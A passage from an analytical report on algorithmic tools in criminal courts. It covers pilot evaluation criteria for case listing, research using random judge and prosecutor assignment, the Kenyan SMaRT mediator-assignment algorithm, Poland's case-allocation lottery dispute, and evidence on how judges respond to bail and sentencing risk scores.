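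Grouping similar hearings could also put lower-tier cases ahead of higher-tier ones. The government has promoted what it calls Blitz Courts, which hear many similar cases over a short period. The first in London were to handle assaults on emergency workers from April 2026, followed by offences such as drug possession or commercial burglary. Many of these cases probably rest mainly on police evidence, which would normally put them in Tier 4. A Blitz Court could therefore hear them before higher-tier cases that are harder to group. The government has also lifted the cap on how many days the Crown Court can sit, so some of these hearings may use extra days without displacing other trials. But if the court could have used those extra days for other trials, those trials still miss a chance to be heard sooner.

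### What the pilots measure

The official criteria for judging the pilots come from Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer to Parliament from the courts minister. There are four, and a tool could improve on each of them without making trials fairer or sooner for the people who most need them:

| Criterion | What an improvement could hide |
|---|---|
| Less administrative effort | Staff save time by accepting forecasts without checking them |
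| Timelier and more consistent listing activity | Lists come out sooner, but trials do not |
| More accurate listing and less rework | Longer slots prevent overruns, but the court hears fewer trials |
| Better use of court capacity | Courtrooms are full of easy cases while difficult ones wait |

The courts service will also ask staff and judges whether they find the tool usable and have confidence in it.

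These are sensible things to measure, and some of them can reveal problems that others miss. A tool that made every slot too long might do well on accuracy but would do badly on capacity. Capacity also matters a great deal to victims and defendants. When a court is nearly full, waits for low-priority cases are very sensitive to small changes, so even a small gain in court time might shorten them. The Victims' Commissioner's *Justice is breaking victims not serving them* welcomes the use of AI to make listing more reliable, and a trial that happens on the promised day would be a real benefit.

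However, none of the criteria covers who gains and who loses. The Judiciary of England and Wales' overview of its new rules, the *National Listing Framework*, describes the efficient use of courtrooms as "not an end in itself". The rules treat it as secondary to matters such as the seriousness of the offence, whether the defendant is in custody and the effect of delay on vulnerable people. A test based on those priorities would compare waiting times for each tier, and separately for defendants in custody and on bail. It would count how often victims and witnesses lost a trial date, and how many then withdrew. It would also follow guilty pleas, abandoned prosecutions and verdicts, though a pilot of a few months could not do this for trials listed years ahead.

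The courts service would also have to separate the tool's effect from that of other changes in 2026. The cap on sitting days ended, new listing rules began in October, and case coordinators are due to start in every court. If Preston's trials started sooner in November than in January, J-AI might not be the cause. The published criteria do not mention any comparison with courts that lack the tool.

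Evidence from other settings is mixed. The Rome judges who booked all of a case's hearings at the start finished cases sooner, but they estimated the number of hearings themselves, and much of the benefit came from hearing cases in a better order. In the Peruvian trial, managers drew up better case lists than the algorithm did. A listing officer may similarly know things the software doesn't, such as which lawyers always overrun.

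Sackman promised that the findings would inform any decision on wider use. She expected to publish an evaluation meeting government research standards only "if we proceed", so the government could decide to expand the tool before outsiders see how well it worked. Leveson had recommended evaluating the main reforms from the start against a clear baseline. The Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette in June that the government should thoroughly evaluate its use of AI in the Crown Court and publish the results.

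## Does it matter who is given the case?

When a listing officer moves a trial to another courtroom to fill a gap, the defendant usually gets a different judge as well as a different date. Police supervisors, chief prosecutors and probation managers also decide who handles a case when they assign it. If everyone available would handle the case the same way, the choice affects only scheduling. Researchers can test whether that is true because many courts assign cases by lottery.

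### How a lottery reveals differences between people

A judge who sends more people to prison may have heard worse crimes, so judges' records alone can't show whether it matters who hears a case. If cases are assigned randomly, each judge receives much the same mix of crimes, evidence and defendants over time, so any gap in their decisions that is too large to be luck must come from the judges. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to the method for economists, notes that some agencies randomise for fairness, and that shift rotations can unintentionally have nearly the same effect.

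Researchers can check whether the lottery was fair by looking at facts that existed before the draw, which should be unrelated to which judge got the case. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020), a study of Brazilian small-claims courts, tested whether the age of the politician in a case was related to which judge heard it.

Small samples can also make identical judges look different. Two judges who would each imprison half of all defendants have about a one-in-five chance of having imprisonment rates at least 20 percentage points apart after 25 cases each. Good studies therefore need many cases per judge. They also leave a defendant's own case out of the judge's average when estimating how the judge's habits affect that defendant.

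Researchers can also use the same lottery to measure how prosecution affects defendants. Suppose a strict prosecutor takes 90 per cent of cases forward and a lenient one takes 70 per cent. Within two years, 36 per cent of the strict prosecutor's defendants and 30 per cent of the lenient one's face a new complaint. The two groups were alike at the start, so the extra prosecutions should account for the gap. Dividing the 6-point gap in new complaints by the 20-point gap in prosecutions gives 0.30, so prosecution raised the chance of a new complaint by 30 percentage points for defendants whose prosecution depended on the draw. This estimate does not apply to people whom both prosecutors would have charged. It is also wrong if the strict prosecutor affects defendants in another way, such as by asking for tougher bail conditions.

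### What the lotteries found

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, judges differed in how they treated Black and white defendants. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan studied randomly assigned felony cases there in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (2012). For each judge, they measured the gap between the shares of Black and white defendants who received a custodial sentence. The gap was 18 percentage points wider for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. They found no significant variation between judges in the racial gap in sentence length.

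The choice of judge can affect a defendant for years. Aizer and Doyle, in *Juvenile incarceration, human capital, and future crime* (2015), followed more than 35,000 young offenders in a large American county. For those whose detention depended on which judge they were assigned, being detained cut the chance of finishing high school by 13 percentage points and raised the chance of adult imprisonment by 23 percentage points.

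Some differences between judges don't fit on a scale from lenient to strict. In North Carolina, some judges order people on probation to attend mental health treatment much more often than others do, which could be seen as either lenient or strict. *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) found that such an order cut reoffending within three years by about 12 percentage points, or 36 per cent.

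Which judge is assigned may affect some results of a case, such as the sentence, but not others. Green and Winik's 2010 study, whose data *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reuses, followed 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C. The court had randomly assigned them to nine groups of judges, whose prison and probation sentences varied substantially. Green and Winik found no detectable effect on whether defendants were rearrested within four years, but with only about 110 defendants per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

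Prosecutors also differ, and at an earlier stage. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2023) examines nonviolent misdemeanours in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Prosecutors there rotated through arraignment (the first court hearing), and the county sent complaints to courtrooms without regard to who was on duty. Agan (2024) counts 315 prosecutors over the period, who declined to prosecute 20.5 per cent of cases on average. For defendants whom some prosecutors would prosecute and others would not, dropping the case cut the likelihood of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53 per cent, and the number of new complaints by 60 per cent.

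*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), the Colorado Department of Public Safety's summary of the research, gives the sample as 67,553 cases. The legal news service Law360 reported that about 10 per cent were on the margin, so in roughly 6,700 cases the decision to prosecute depended on which prosecutor happened to be in the courtroom. The choice of prosecutor probably made no difference to that decision in the other 90 per cent. That choice may also have changed fewer verdicts than prosecutions, since 74 per cent of the prosecuted cases ended without a conviction.

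### When assignment changes the result

These studies imply that a tool can change what happens to a case just by choosing the person, without recommending any result. Suppose prosecutor A declines 30 per cent of cases and prosecutor B declines 10 per cent, whatever the offence. Their office has 100 shoplifting cases and 100 trespass cases. It can divide both types equally by lottery, or use a tool that makes each prosecutor a specialist, with A taking the shoplifting and B the trespass:

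| | Lottery | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting cases declined | 20 | 30 |
| Trespass cases declined | 20 | 10 |
| Total declined | 40 | 40 |

Neither prosecutor has changed how they decide, and a manager who looks only at the total will see no effect. But for someone accused of trespass, the chance of having the case dropped has fallen from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

The tool has this effect only if its assignments differ from the ones the office would have made anyway. If the supervisor already gave all the shoplifting cases to A, software that does the same may save time but won't change any results. If the tool replaces one fair lottery with another, individual defendants will get different prosecutors, but nobody's chances change. To measure the effect, an office would need to know who would have received each file without the tool, so supervisors could record their own choice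 before they see the suggestion.

### How an algorithm could choose people by their results

A Kenyan project shows how an algorithm might use differences between mediators to assign cases, though it concerns civil disputes rather than criminal ones. Kenyan courts send some civil cases to a court-appointed mediator, who has 70 days to help the parties reach an agreement before the case goes to trial. A court officer picks the mediator, who must be accredited for that court and type of dispute and should preferably have no more than three cases at once.

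*SMaRT* (Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that would propose one of more than 2,000 mediators for each new case, and the officer would approve the choice. The algorithm first estimates each mediator's value added, an idea from research on teachers. A regression predicts how likely a case is to end in agreement, given its type, court, period and route into mediation. If a case has a 50 per cent chance of agreement, the mediator scores +0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails.

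A mediator who settles three out of four such cases averages +0.25, but that could easily be luck, so the method shrinks each average towards zero, more strongly for mediators with few cases. Under the paper's estimate of how much mediators really differ, and assuming outcomes are otherwise as random as a coin toss, an average of +0.25 would count as about +0.06 after four cases and +0.19 after 40.

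By this measure, a mediator one standard deviation above the average raises the chance of agreement by about 13 percentage points. That is a large difference, but officers did not assign past cases at random. If they gave easier disputes to mediators they liked, in ways the regression doesn't capture, the estimates would overstate how effective those mediators are.

The algorithm also has to collect data on new mediators. If it always chose the mediator with the best record, it might never collect enough to show that a new one was better. One version of SMaRT uses Thompson sampling, which treats each estimate as a range of plausible values, draws a value at random from each range, and uses the draws in place of the estimates. A new mediator's range is wide, so the draw is sometimes high enough for them to be assigned a case, and the outcome then narrows the range. Some parties therefore get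 a mediator partly so that the system can collect data on that mediator, which would be much harder to justify to someone facing prison.

Finally, the algorithm weighs agreements against workload. It looks for the assignments that maximise:

*expected agreements − λ × (sum of squared overloads)*

The penalty for overloading a mediator is λ (lambda), a number that administrators choose, multiplied by the square of the number of cases above the mediator's limit. Each extra case therefore adds more than the last. If λ is 0.05, the first case over the limit adds 0.05, the second 0.15 and the third 0.25. The algorithm should assign that first extra case only if the mediator is at least 5 percentage points better than the best alternative. It also simulates disputes that may arrive soon, so it may reserve a strong mediator for a court that has nobody else as good.

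Farabi and colleagues tested SMaRT in simulations based on 30,633 real cases from 2016 to 2025. In one set the algorithm knew each mediator's true skill, and in another it had to learn it, starting from past records:

| Method | Agreement rate, skill known | Agreement rate, skill learned | Overload, skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least busy mediator | 46.7% | – | – |
| Best-rated mediator, within limits where possible | 56.9% | 47.3% | 0.38 |
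| Thompson sampling, within limits where possible | – | 48.9% | 0.31 |
| SMaRT, λ = 0.01 | 61.7% | 49.5% | 9.31 |
| SMaRT, λ = 0.5 | 57.4% | 48.9% | 0.29 |

Overload is the number of excess cases an average mediator has each day, added up over a year. The SMaRT figures for learned skill come from the version that uses Thompson sampling.

With perfect knowledge of mediators' skill, SMaRT's agreement rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of choosing the least busy mediator. That method ignores skill, so its rate should be about the same in both sets of simulations. If so, SMaRT's advantage falls to about 3 points when it has to learn who is good. In that case it beat ordinary Thompson sampling by only 0.6 points and produced about 30 times as much overload, though this was still only nine days a year.

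The workload term doesn't guarantee equal shares either. It penalises overload but not idleness, so a mediator with a poor rating can go without cases. On the Gini index, where 0 per cent means equal caseloads, SMaRT with learned skill scored 47 to 52 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for choosing the least busy mediator.

The simulations also generate outcomes from the same formula the algorithm relies on, and extra work never makes a simulated mediator worse. Real mediators may not behave like that. Farabi and colleagues have approval for a year-long randomised trial, which should be a much better test.

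### What would success mean for a prosecutor?

Agreement is a defensible target in mediation because both sides have to accept it, even if one of them accepts mainly because a trial would cost too much. Prosecution has no equally defensible target. If an office aimed for convictions, the algorithm would favour prosecutors who press on with cases that others would drop. The Suffolk County results suggest that this could increase crime, since prosecuting marginal defendants led to more new complaints. Aiming for fewer new complaints would favour lenient prosecutors, and victims could reasonably object. Aiming for speed would favour prosecutors who close files quickly, whether or not their decisions are right.

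The idea is even harder to apply to judges. The regression would work just as well with "convicted" in place of "agreed", but a judge's value added would then measure how much more often that judge convicts than colleagues with similar cases. Assigning cases by that measure would mean choosing judges by the verdict they are likely to reach. An office could use successful appeals instead, but the parties appeal only some cases, and appeal judges differ from each other too.

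### How to weigh a caseload

Sharing work out evenly seems safer, because it doesn't require a view on which result is right. Many systems, including Italy's GIADA, do this by weighting cases, often by the average time each type takes. The hours that Rhodes recorded in Los Angeles work out to 24 for an ordinary burglary trial and 39 for a robbery trial, so a prosecutor with ten robbery trials would have about as much work as one with 16 burglary trials.

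Case weights based on past practice can perpetuate neglect. If an office has always rushed its domestic abuse files, its time records will make these files appear to need little time. Staff will then be given more of them and have to keep rushing.

The effect of workload is less clear, because the studies of Israeli civil courts and the Los Angeles career-criminal unit differ on whether extra time per case changes results. Still, AlgorithmWatch's *All Rise For the Honorable AI* reports that some Polish judges handle up to 600 cases a year, about three every working day, and it would be surprising if that made no difference.

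### Risk forecasts and supervision in Philadelphia

The evidence is better for probation, because Philadelphia's probation department took part in randomised trials. According to the National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, University of Pennsylvania researchers built a tool to help the department give fewer cases to officers who supervise high-risk people. The tool, a random forest, classifies each new case as high, moderate or low risk, which determines how closely the department supervises the person.

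In *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (2010), Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues tested lighter supervision with an earlier forecasting model. They identified 1,559 people who the model predicted would not face serious charges within two years, and randomly assigned them to standard or reduced supervision. The standard group visited the probation office about 4.5 times a year and the reduced group about 2.4 times. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in new offending. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of evaluated programmes, reports no significant difference in returns to custody either.

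This is good evidence that the department could halve office visits for these people without a large increase in crime. But the trial had only about 780 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 3 percentage points. Everyone in the trial had a low-risk forecast, so it tested the supervision and not the forecast.

A later trial by Hyatt and Barnes (2017) studied men at the other end of the scale, who had a new high-risk forecast. According to CrimeSolutions, it assigned 447 cases to intensive supervision and 385 to regular probation. After a year, the men under intensive supervision had committed no fewer offences, but they absconded more, officers recorded more breaches of probation rules, and more of the men ended up in custody. The forecast never recommended custody, but for some of these men, the closer supervision that followed a high-risk label would have been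 enough to lead to it.

### Why many courts draw lots

An older worry among judges and lawyers is that someone will use assignment to fix a case. Under Germany's constitution, nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. A rule set in advance, like Austria's, and a fair lottery both stop officials from picking a judge once they know who the defendant is. A defendant can still get the strictest judge in the court, because neither method makes judges decide alike.

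The European Court of Human Rights treats the assignment of cases as part of the right to a "tribunal established by law". In *DMD Group v. Slovakia* (2010), the president of a district court had changed the court's work schedule, taken over a case himself and decided it the same day. In *Miracle Europe v. Hungary* (2016), the head of the national judicial office had moved a case to a different court. The Court found a violation both times, largely because the law left these officials too much discretion. Both were civil cases, but the right also covers criminal trials. The Hungarian case matters most for assignment software, because the official reason for the move was to balance workloads by relieving a busy court.

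### The dispute over Poland's lottery

Poland's Ministry of Justice developed and wrote the rules for SLPS, the software that assigns cases to judges at random, when the minister was also the country's chief prosecutor. Campaigners wanted to know how it worked, but in 2018 a Warsaw court refused to treat the algorithm as public information, according to DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*. A higher court ruled in July 2021 that the algorithm was public information, as the Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland* reports.

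The ministry then published a 46-page description of the algorithm. The source code stayed secret, and Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* criticises a court ruling that the code is not public information. An engineer who reviewed the description for the foundation Moje Państwo pointed out that to check a draw, people would need both the code and its inputs, such as the list of judges and the coefficients that set each judge's share of cases. Anyone who can secretly remove a judge from the list can influence the result even if the draw itself is fair. He also wanted the randomness to come from a public source, such as that day's lottery results or share prices, so that outsiders could repeat the draw.

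DELab UW quotes Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which concluded that the project had not achieved random and even allocation by the end of the audit because functions were missing. Some judges also complained that they received far more cases than their colleagues.

In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that IT specialists believed one person in the ministry could determine which judge got which case, according to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025). He announced that, for panels of three, the software would draw only the rapporteur, the judge who leads on the case. The head of the court department would choose the other two under a set procedure. Brussels Signal's *In Tusk’s Poland, justice isn’t blind* (2025), an opinion piece, objected that court presidents loyal to the government could now hand-pick panels for political cases. Both complaints may have merit, because a lottery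 that nobody can inspect deserves suspicion and two chosen judges can outvote one drawn at random.

Cases about the system have also reached the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba) z dnia 14 listopada 2024 r* (2024), on a Polish rule that kept breaches of the allocation rules out of appeals, held that a state can't bar appeal courts from ever examining such breaches. A later case concerned a Warsaw judge whose court released her from cases she already had. SLPS then drew a replacement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that a random draw after an improper removal can hide the impropriety because the result looks like chance.

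The arithmetic supports that worry. Suppose three of a court's ten judges would probably acquit a defendant. A single draw has a 70 per cent chance of picking one of the other seven. If an official who wants a conviction can remove any of the three who is picked and draw once more from the remaining nine judges, the chance rises to 7/10 + (3/10 × 7/9), or about 93 per cent, even though both draws are fair.

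In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, the Court's adviser on the case, concluded that random allocation by software was acceptable if it had safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. He objected to letting a court body take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the Court's judgment of 15 October accepted a panel drawn after a judge had asked to be released, even though she could not challenge the reallocation. The Court also said that SLPS should run on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

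### Expertise against protection from steering

A pure lottery protects against steering, but it ignores experience and availability. A prosecutor who has handled 50 child abuse cases will probably deal better with a frightened young witness than one who has handled none, and a lottery across the whole office would often pick the less experienced one. It could also pick someone who is ill, on leave or halfway through a long trial.

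The argument for a lottery is weaker for prosecutors than for judges. Prosecutors usually work in a hierarchy where a superior can lawfully reassign a case, and defendants generally have no right to a particular prosecutor. But the Suffolk County results show that a chief prosecutor who controls assignment can influence who faces charges without giving instructions about any case.

The reason for an assignment therefore matters a great deal. A tool that matches specialisms or evens out hours may change results, but it isn't designed to produce any particular result. An algorithm like SMaRT, however, chooses people by how their cases end. Using one in a criminal court would steer results, even if everyone involved meant well.

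Courts can keep most of the benefits of expertise without letting anyone choose the judge for a particular case. They can decide in advance which judges are qualified for each type of case, set the workload weights, and then draw a judge from that pool, much as Lithuania's allocation module does. This works better with a large pool. If only two judges are qualified to hear fraud, the person or software that labels a case as fraud has already excluded every other judge.

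## Do judges follow advice they are free to ignore?

An advisory tool can also change a case by influencing the official who decides it. The best measurements of this influence come from bail and sentencing. Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime, often with a recommendation. Judges may ignore both, but they have to rule on every case, so researchers can compare each ruling with the advice.

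People usually worry about automation bias, where judges trust the machine too much, but judges could also ignore good advice.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, their risk of missing a hearing and their risk of being arrested again. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation. The main choice is between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must pay before leaving jail.

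Court staff calculated the scores for everyone but gave them to the judge in only half the cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff supplied a printout of the scores only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the two groups should have been alike except for the printout.

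In the hearings studied in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), a judicial officer called a commissioner decided on bail, and the prosecutor and defence lawyer received the printout too. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the recommendation. If nobody mentioned the scores, the member of staff who had calculated them frequently did. The trial therefore tested advice that was hard to overlook. Some of the advice's effect may have come through the prosecutor, because the commissioner ordinarily granted a signature bond when the prosecutor agreed to one.

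A single commissioner heard the overwhelming majority of the cases in the trial, although research papers on it sometimes refer to "judges". The trial therefore measures mainly how one person responded to the scores, and it can't show how much judges differ. He was also a willing user, who told Greiner and colleagues that the PSA was the best tool he had. A sceptical commissioner might have ignored the printouts.

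### Agreement and influence

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, counting only each person's first arrest. When the commissioner had the printout, his decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time. That could look like heavy reliance on the tool, but his decisions also matched 69.9 per cent of the time when he had no printout:

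| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The influence of the advice is the difference between the two rates of agreement:

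*influence = agreement with the printout − agreement without it*

The printout raised the share of decisions that matched the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That is roughly one extra decision in 18. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, because the commissioner's decisions and the formula's recommendations were based on much the same criminal records and both were usually for a signature bond. Even if his decisions had been unrelated to the recommendations, the two would have matched about 57 per cent of the time.

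The commissioner imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the printout. But with the printout, he imposed it more often on people the tool rated as risky and less often on others, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The 5.6-point figure may underestimate the PSA's effect. The commissioner told Greiner and colleagues that, as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the cases without a printout, which would have made his decisions in the two groups more alike. He also said he paid less attention to the final recommendation than to the scores behind it, so measuring agreement with the recommendation may leave out some of the scores' effect.

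### Better decisions, or only different ones?

To find out whether the printout improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with the selective labels problem. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then missed a hearing or was arrested again, or to set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show only the first kind of mistake, because nobody knows how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

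Random assignment lets the researchers measure the change in mistaken cash bail decisions without knowing how many there were to begin with. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a mistake. If the share who correctly get a signature bond rises by 1 percentage point, the share who wrongly get cash bail must fall by 1 point.

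They found no significant change. For new arrests, Imai and colleagues' counts imply that each kind of mistake fell by about 1 percentage point, or a little under 2 points in total. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a modest improvement or a modest harm.

Following the tool every time would probably have been worse than letting the commissioner decide. He departed from it mostly to be more lenient, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following its recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than he did.

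These results come from the trial's early data. In the journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) say the sample was about 40 per cent of the enrolled cases and describe the results as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the final results, also reports modest changes in the direction of the advice. The changes were larger than average for some people. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the printout was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

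Even so, the printout had no significant effect on new arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the end of the case or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues think the likely reasons are that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County and that cash bail seems to have had little deterrent effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a much better score could not have prevented many crimes by changing bail decisions.

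The advice changed some people's bail conditions but had no measurable effect on what happened afterwards. Whether it changed results therefore depends on whether the bail decision itself counts as a result, as it does for someone who has to find $500 to get out of jail.

*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that staff would print the scores for all eligible defendants from January 2020, months before even the interim report. The commissioner, who had by then used the tool for more than two years, told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail. Such confidence is poor evidence that a tool works, even when it comes from an official who has used it for years.

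### Sentencing in Virginia

The evidence from Virginia covers many more judges but is not from a randomised trial. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened when judges there began to receive risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so the advice did influence them. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that these sentencing changes reduced reoffending.

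Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, so a study of the first few months could overstate a tool's lasting influence. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, one would expect their use of the scores to have risen.

*Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports that Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders classed 46 per cent of the people it assessed as low risk, which made them eligible for an alternative to the usual sentence. Judges took up the tool's main suggestion, an alternative sentence, for only 42 per cent of this group, and the rate varied widely between judges and between judicial circuits.

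In some of the 58 per cent of cases where judges didn't follow the advice, they may have lacked alternatives to prison rather than disagreed with it. A strong majority of the Virginia judges who answered a survey said they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge who accepts that someone is low risk can't send them to a treatment programme that doesn't exist. The 42 per cent is equally hard to attribute to the advice, because some of those people would have avoided prison without any score.

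Judges' freedom to override the advice lets them correct errors in a score, but it also leaves room for their own bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports a further finding by Stevenson and Doleac about when Virginia judges departed from the recommendation. Age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient departures, and race was linked to longer sentences for Black defendants.

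### Judges who follow the advice more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, compares judges who usually follow a risk score's recommendations with judges who usually don't. Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to each group. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often.

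If the two groups of judges had similar defendants, the stricter judges could apparently have released many more people without increasing crime. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this would happen if the judges who follow the advice less often followed it more.

But the comparison does not show that the tool made the judges who often followed it lenient. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 per cent of defendants, and two judges never look at it. One releases 90 per cent of defendants and the other releases 30 per cent. If their choices are unrelated to the recommendations, the first judge will agree with the tool in about 74 per cent of cases and the second in about 38 per cent. The more lenient judge will seem to follow the advice, although the tool has influenced neither. Lotteries for assigning cases have shown that judges differ in leniency even without a tool.

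In the RAND study, half of the variation between judges in how often they followed the recommendations was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about them.

Some judges do better than the algorithm when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, uses the random assignment of cases to compare 62 judges' decisions with the algorithm's recommendations. The study also uses details collected from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and the defendant's address, to examine what the better judges might have noticed.

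The judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. The better judges seem to have used their extra information well, while the others seem to have let a striking but unhelpful detail sway them. With 62 judges, this evidence is only suggestive. But it makes an office's override rate hard to judge on its own, because a high rate could come from either group.

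Judges who must consult a risk score do not necessarily follow it. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before trial, but judges evidently kept detaining many people whom the tool would have released. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations in every case.

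### The wider evidence

A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined the results of 22 observational studies. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that risk assessment tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without the tool. If courts locked up 40 per cent of people without a tool, a ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30 per cent. A ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30 per cent to about 27 per cent.

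Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, although a fall from 40 to 30 per cent would matter a great deal to the people involved. The bigger problem is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

In Dane County, a simple comparison of the years before and after the county adopted the PSA would have made the effects of other reforms look like effects of the PSA. Around the same time, the county also brought first hearings forward, sent text message reminders about court dates and more often issued citations instead of making arrests. The median wait for a first bail hearing fell from about 65 hours to 48. The randomised trial could separate the PSA's effects from those of the other reforms because those reforms applied to both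 groups.

Experiments outside court also find limited influence. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found in the same year that advice made participants more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm. A participant's mistake in these experiments could not send anyone to jail or put a victim in danger, as a judge's mistake can.

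In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They cite the high override rates, the lack of a significant change in errors in Dane County and the scores' declining influence in Virginia. This evidence counts against the claim that judges simply defer to machines. It comes from real decisions as well as experiments, and from different American courts with different tools.

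The conclusion about the size of the effect seems sound for the tools studied. The conclusion about over-reliance is weaker, because a high override rate can't rule it out. A judge who rejects a quarter of the recommendations may still accept some bad ones among the rest. A more direct test is whether judges make more mistakes when they see the advice. The only randomised trial in the review found no significant increase, but it had a wide margin of error and mostly involved one commissioner. The review also reports that he followed the advice 70 per cent of the time with the printout, but by the trial's own counts his decisions matched the advice about 70 per cent of the time without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it.

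Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge other limits. They chose studies through targeted searches rather than an exhaustive one. The good studies cover a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States, and most of those tools use older statistical methods. They also say it is impossible to tell from the evidence whether a more advanced model would have a larger effect.

### From a bail hearing to a triage list

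Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review does not cover case triage. They mention triage as a separate use of AI and exclude research on case classification. Applying their conclusion to a ranked list of cases therefore requires an argument that triage is similar to the uses they reviewed.

Time pressure alone does not guarantee that officials will follow a software recommendation. In Dane County, bail hearings typically took three to seven minutes each, and the commissioner dealt with about 20 to 40 people in a session. He still disagreed with the recommendation in a quarter of the cases where he had it.

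The difference is that the commissioner had to look at every case. He had the charges and a sworn police statement with or without the printout. The arrested person stood in front of him, a defence lawyer could argue against the score, and the commissioner had to announce his decision in open court. The defendant could later ask a judge to review the bail. A complaint at number 300 on a prosecutor's list normally has none of these safeguards, and the person who made it may not even know that the list exists.

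Disagreeing with the advice also takes more work in triage than in a bail hearing. A hearing lasts about as long whether the commissioner accepts or rejects the recommendation, but a prosecutor has to find time to open the file before challenging a low rank. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, but the courtroom studies do not test settings where disagreeing takes extra work.

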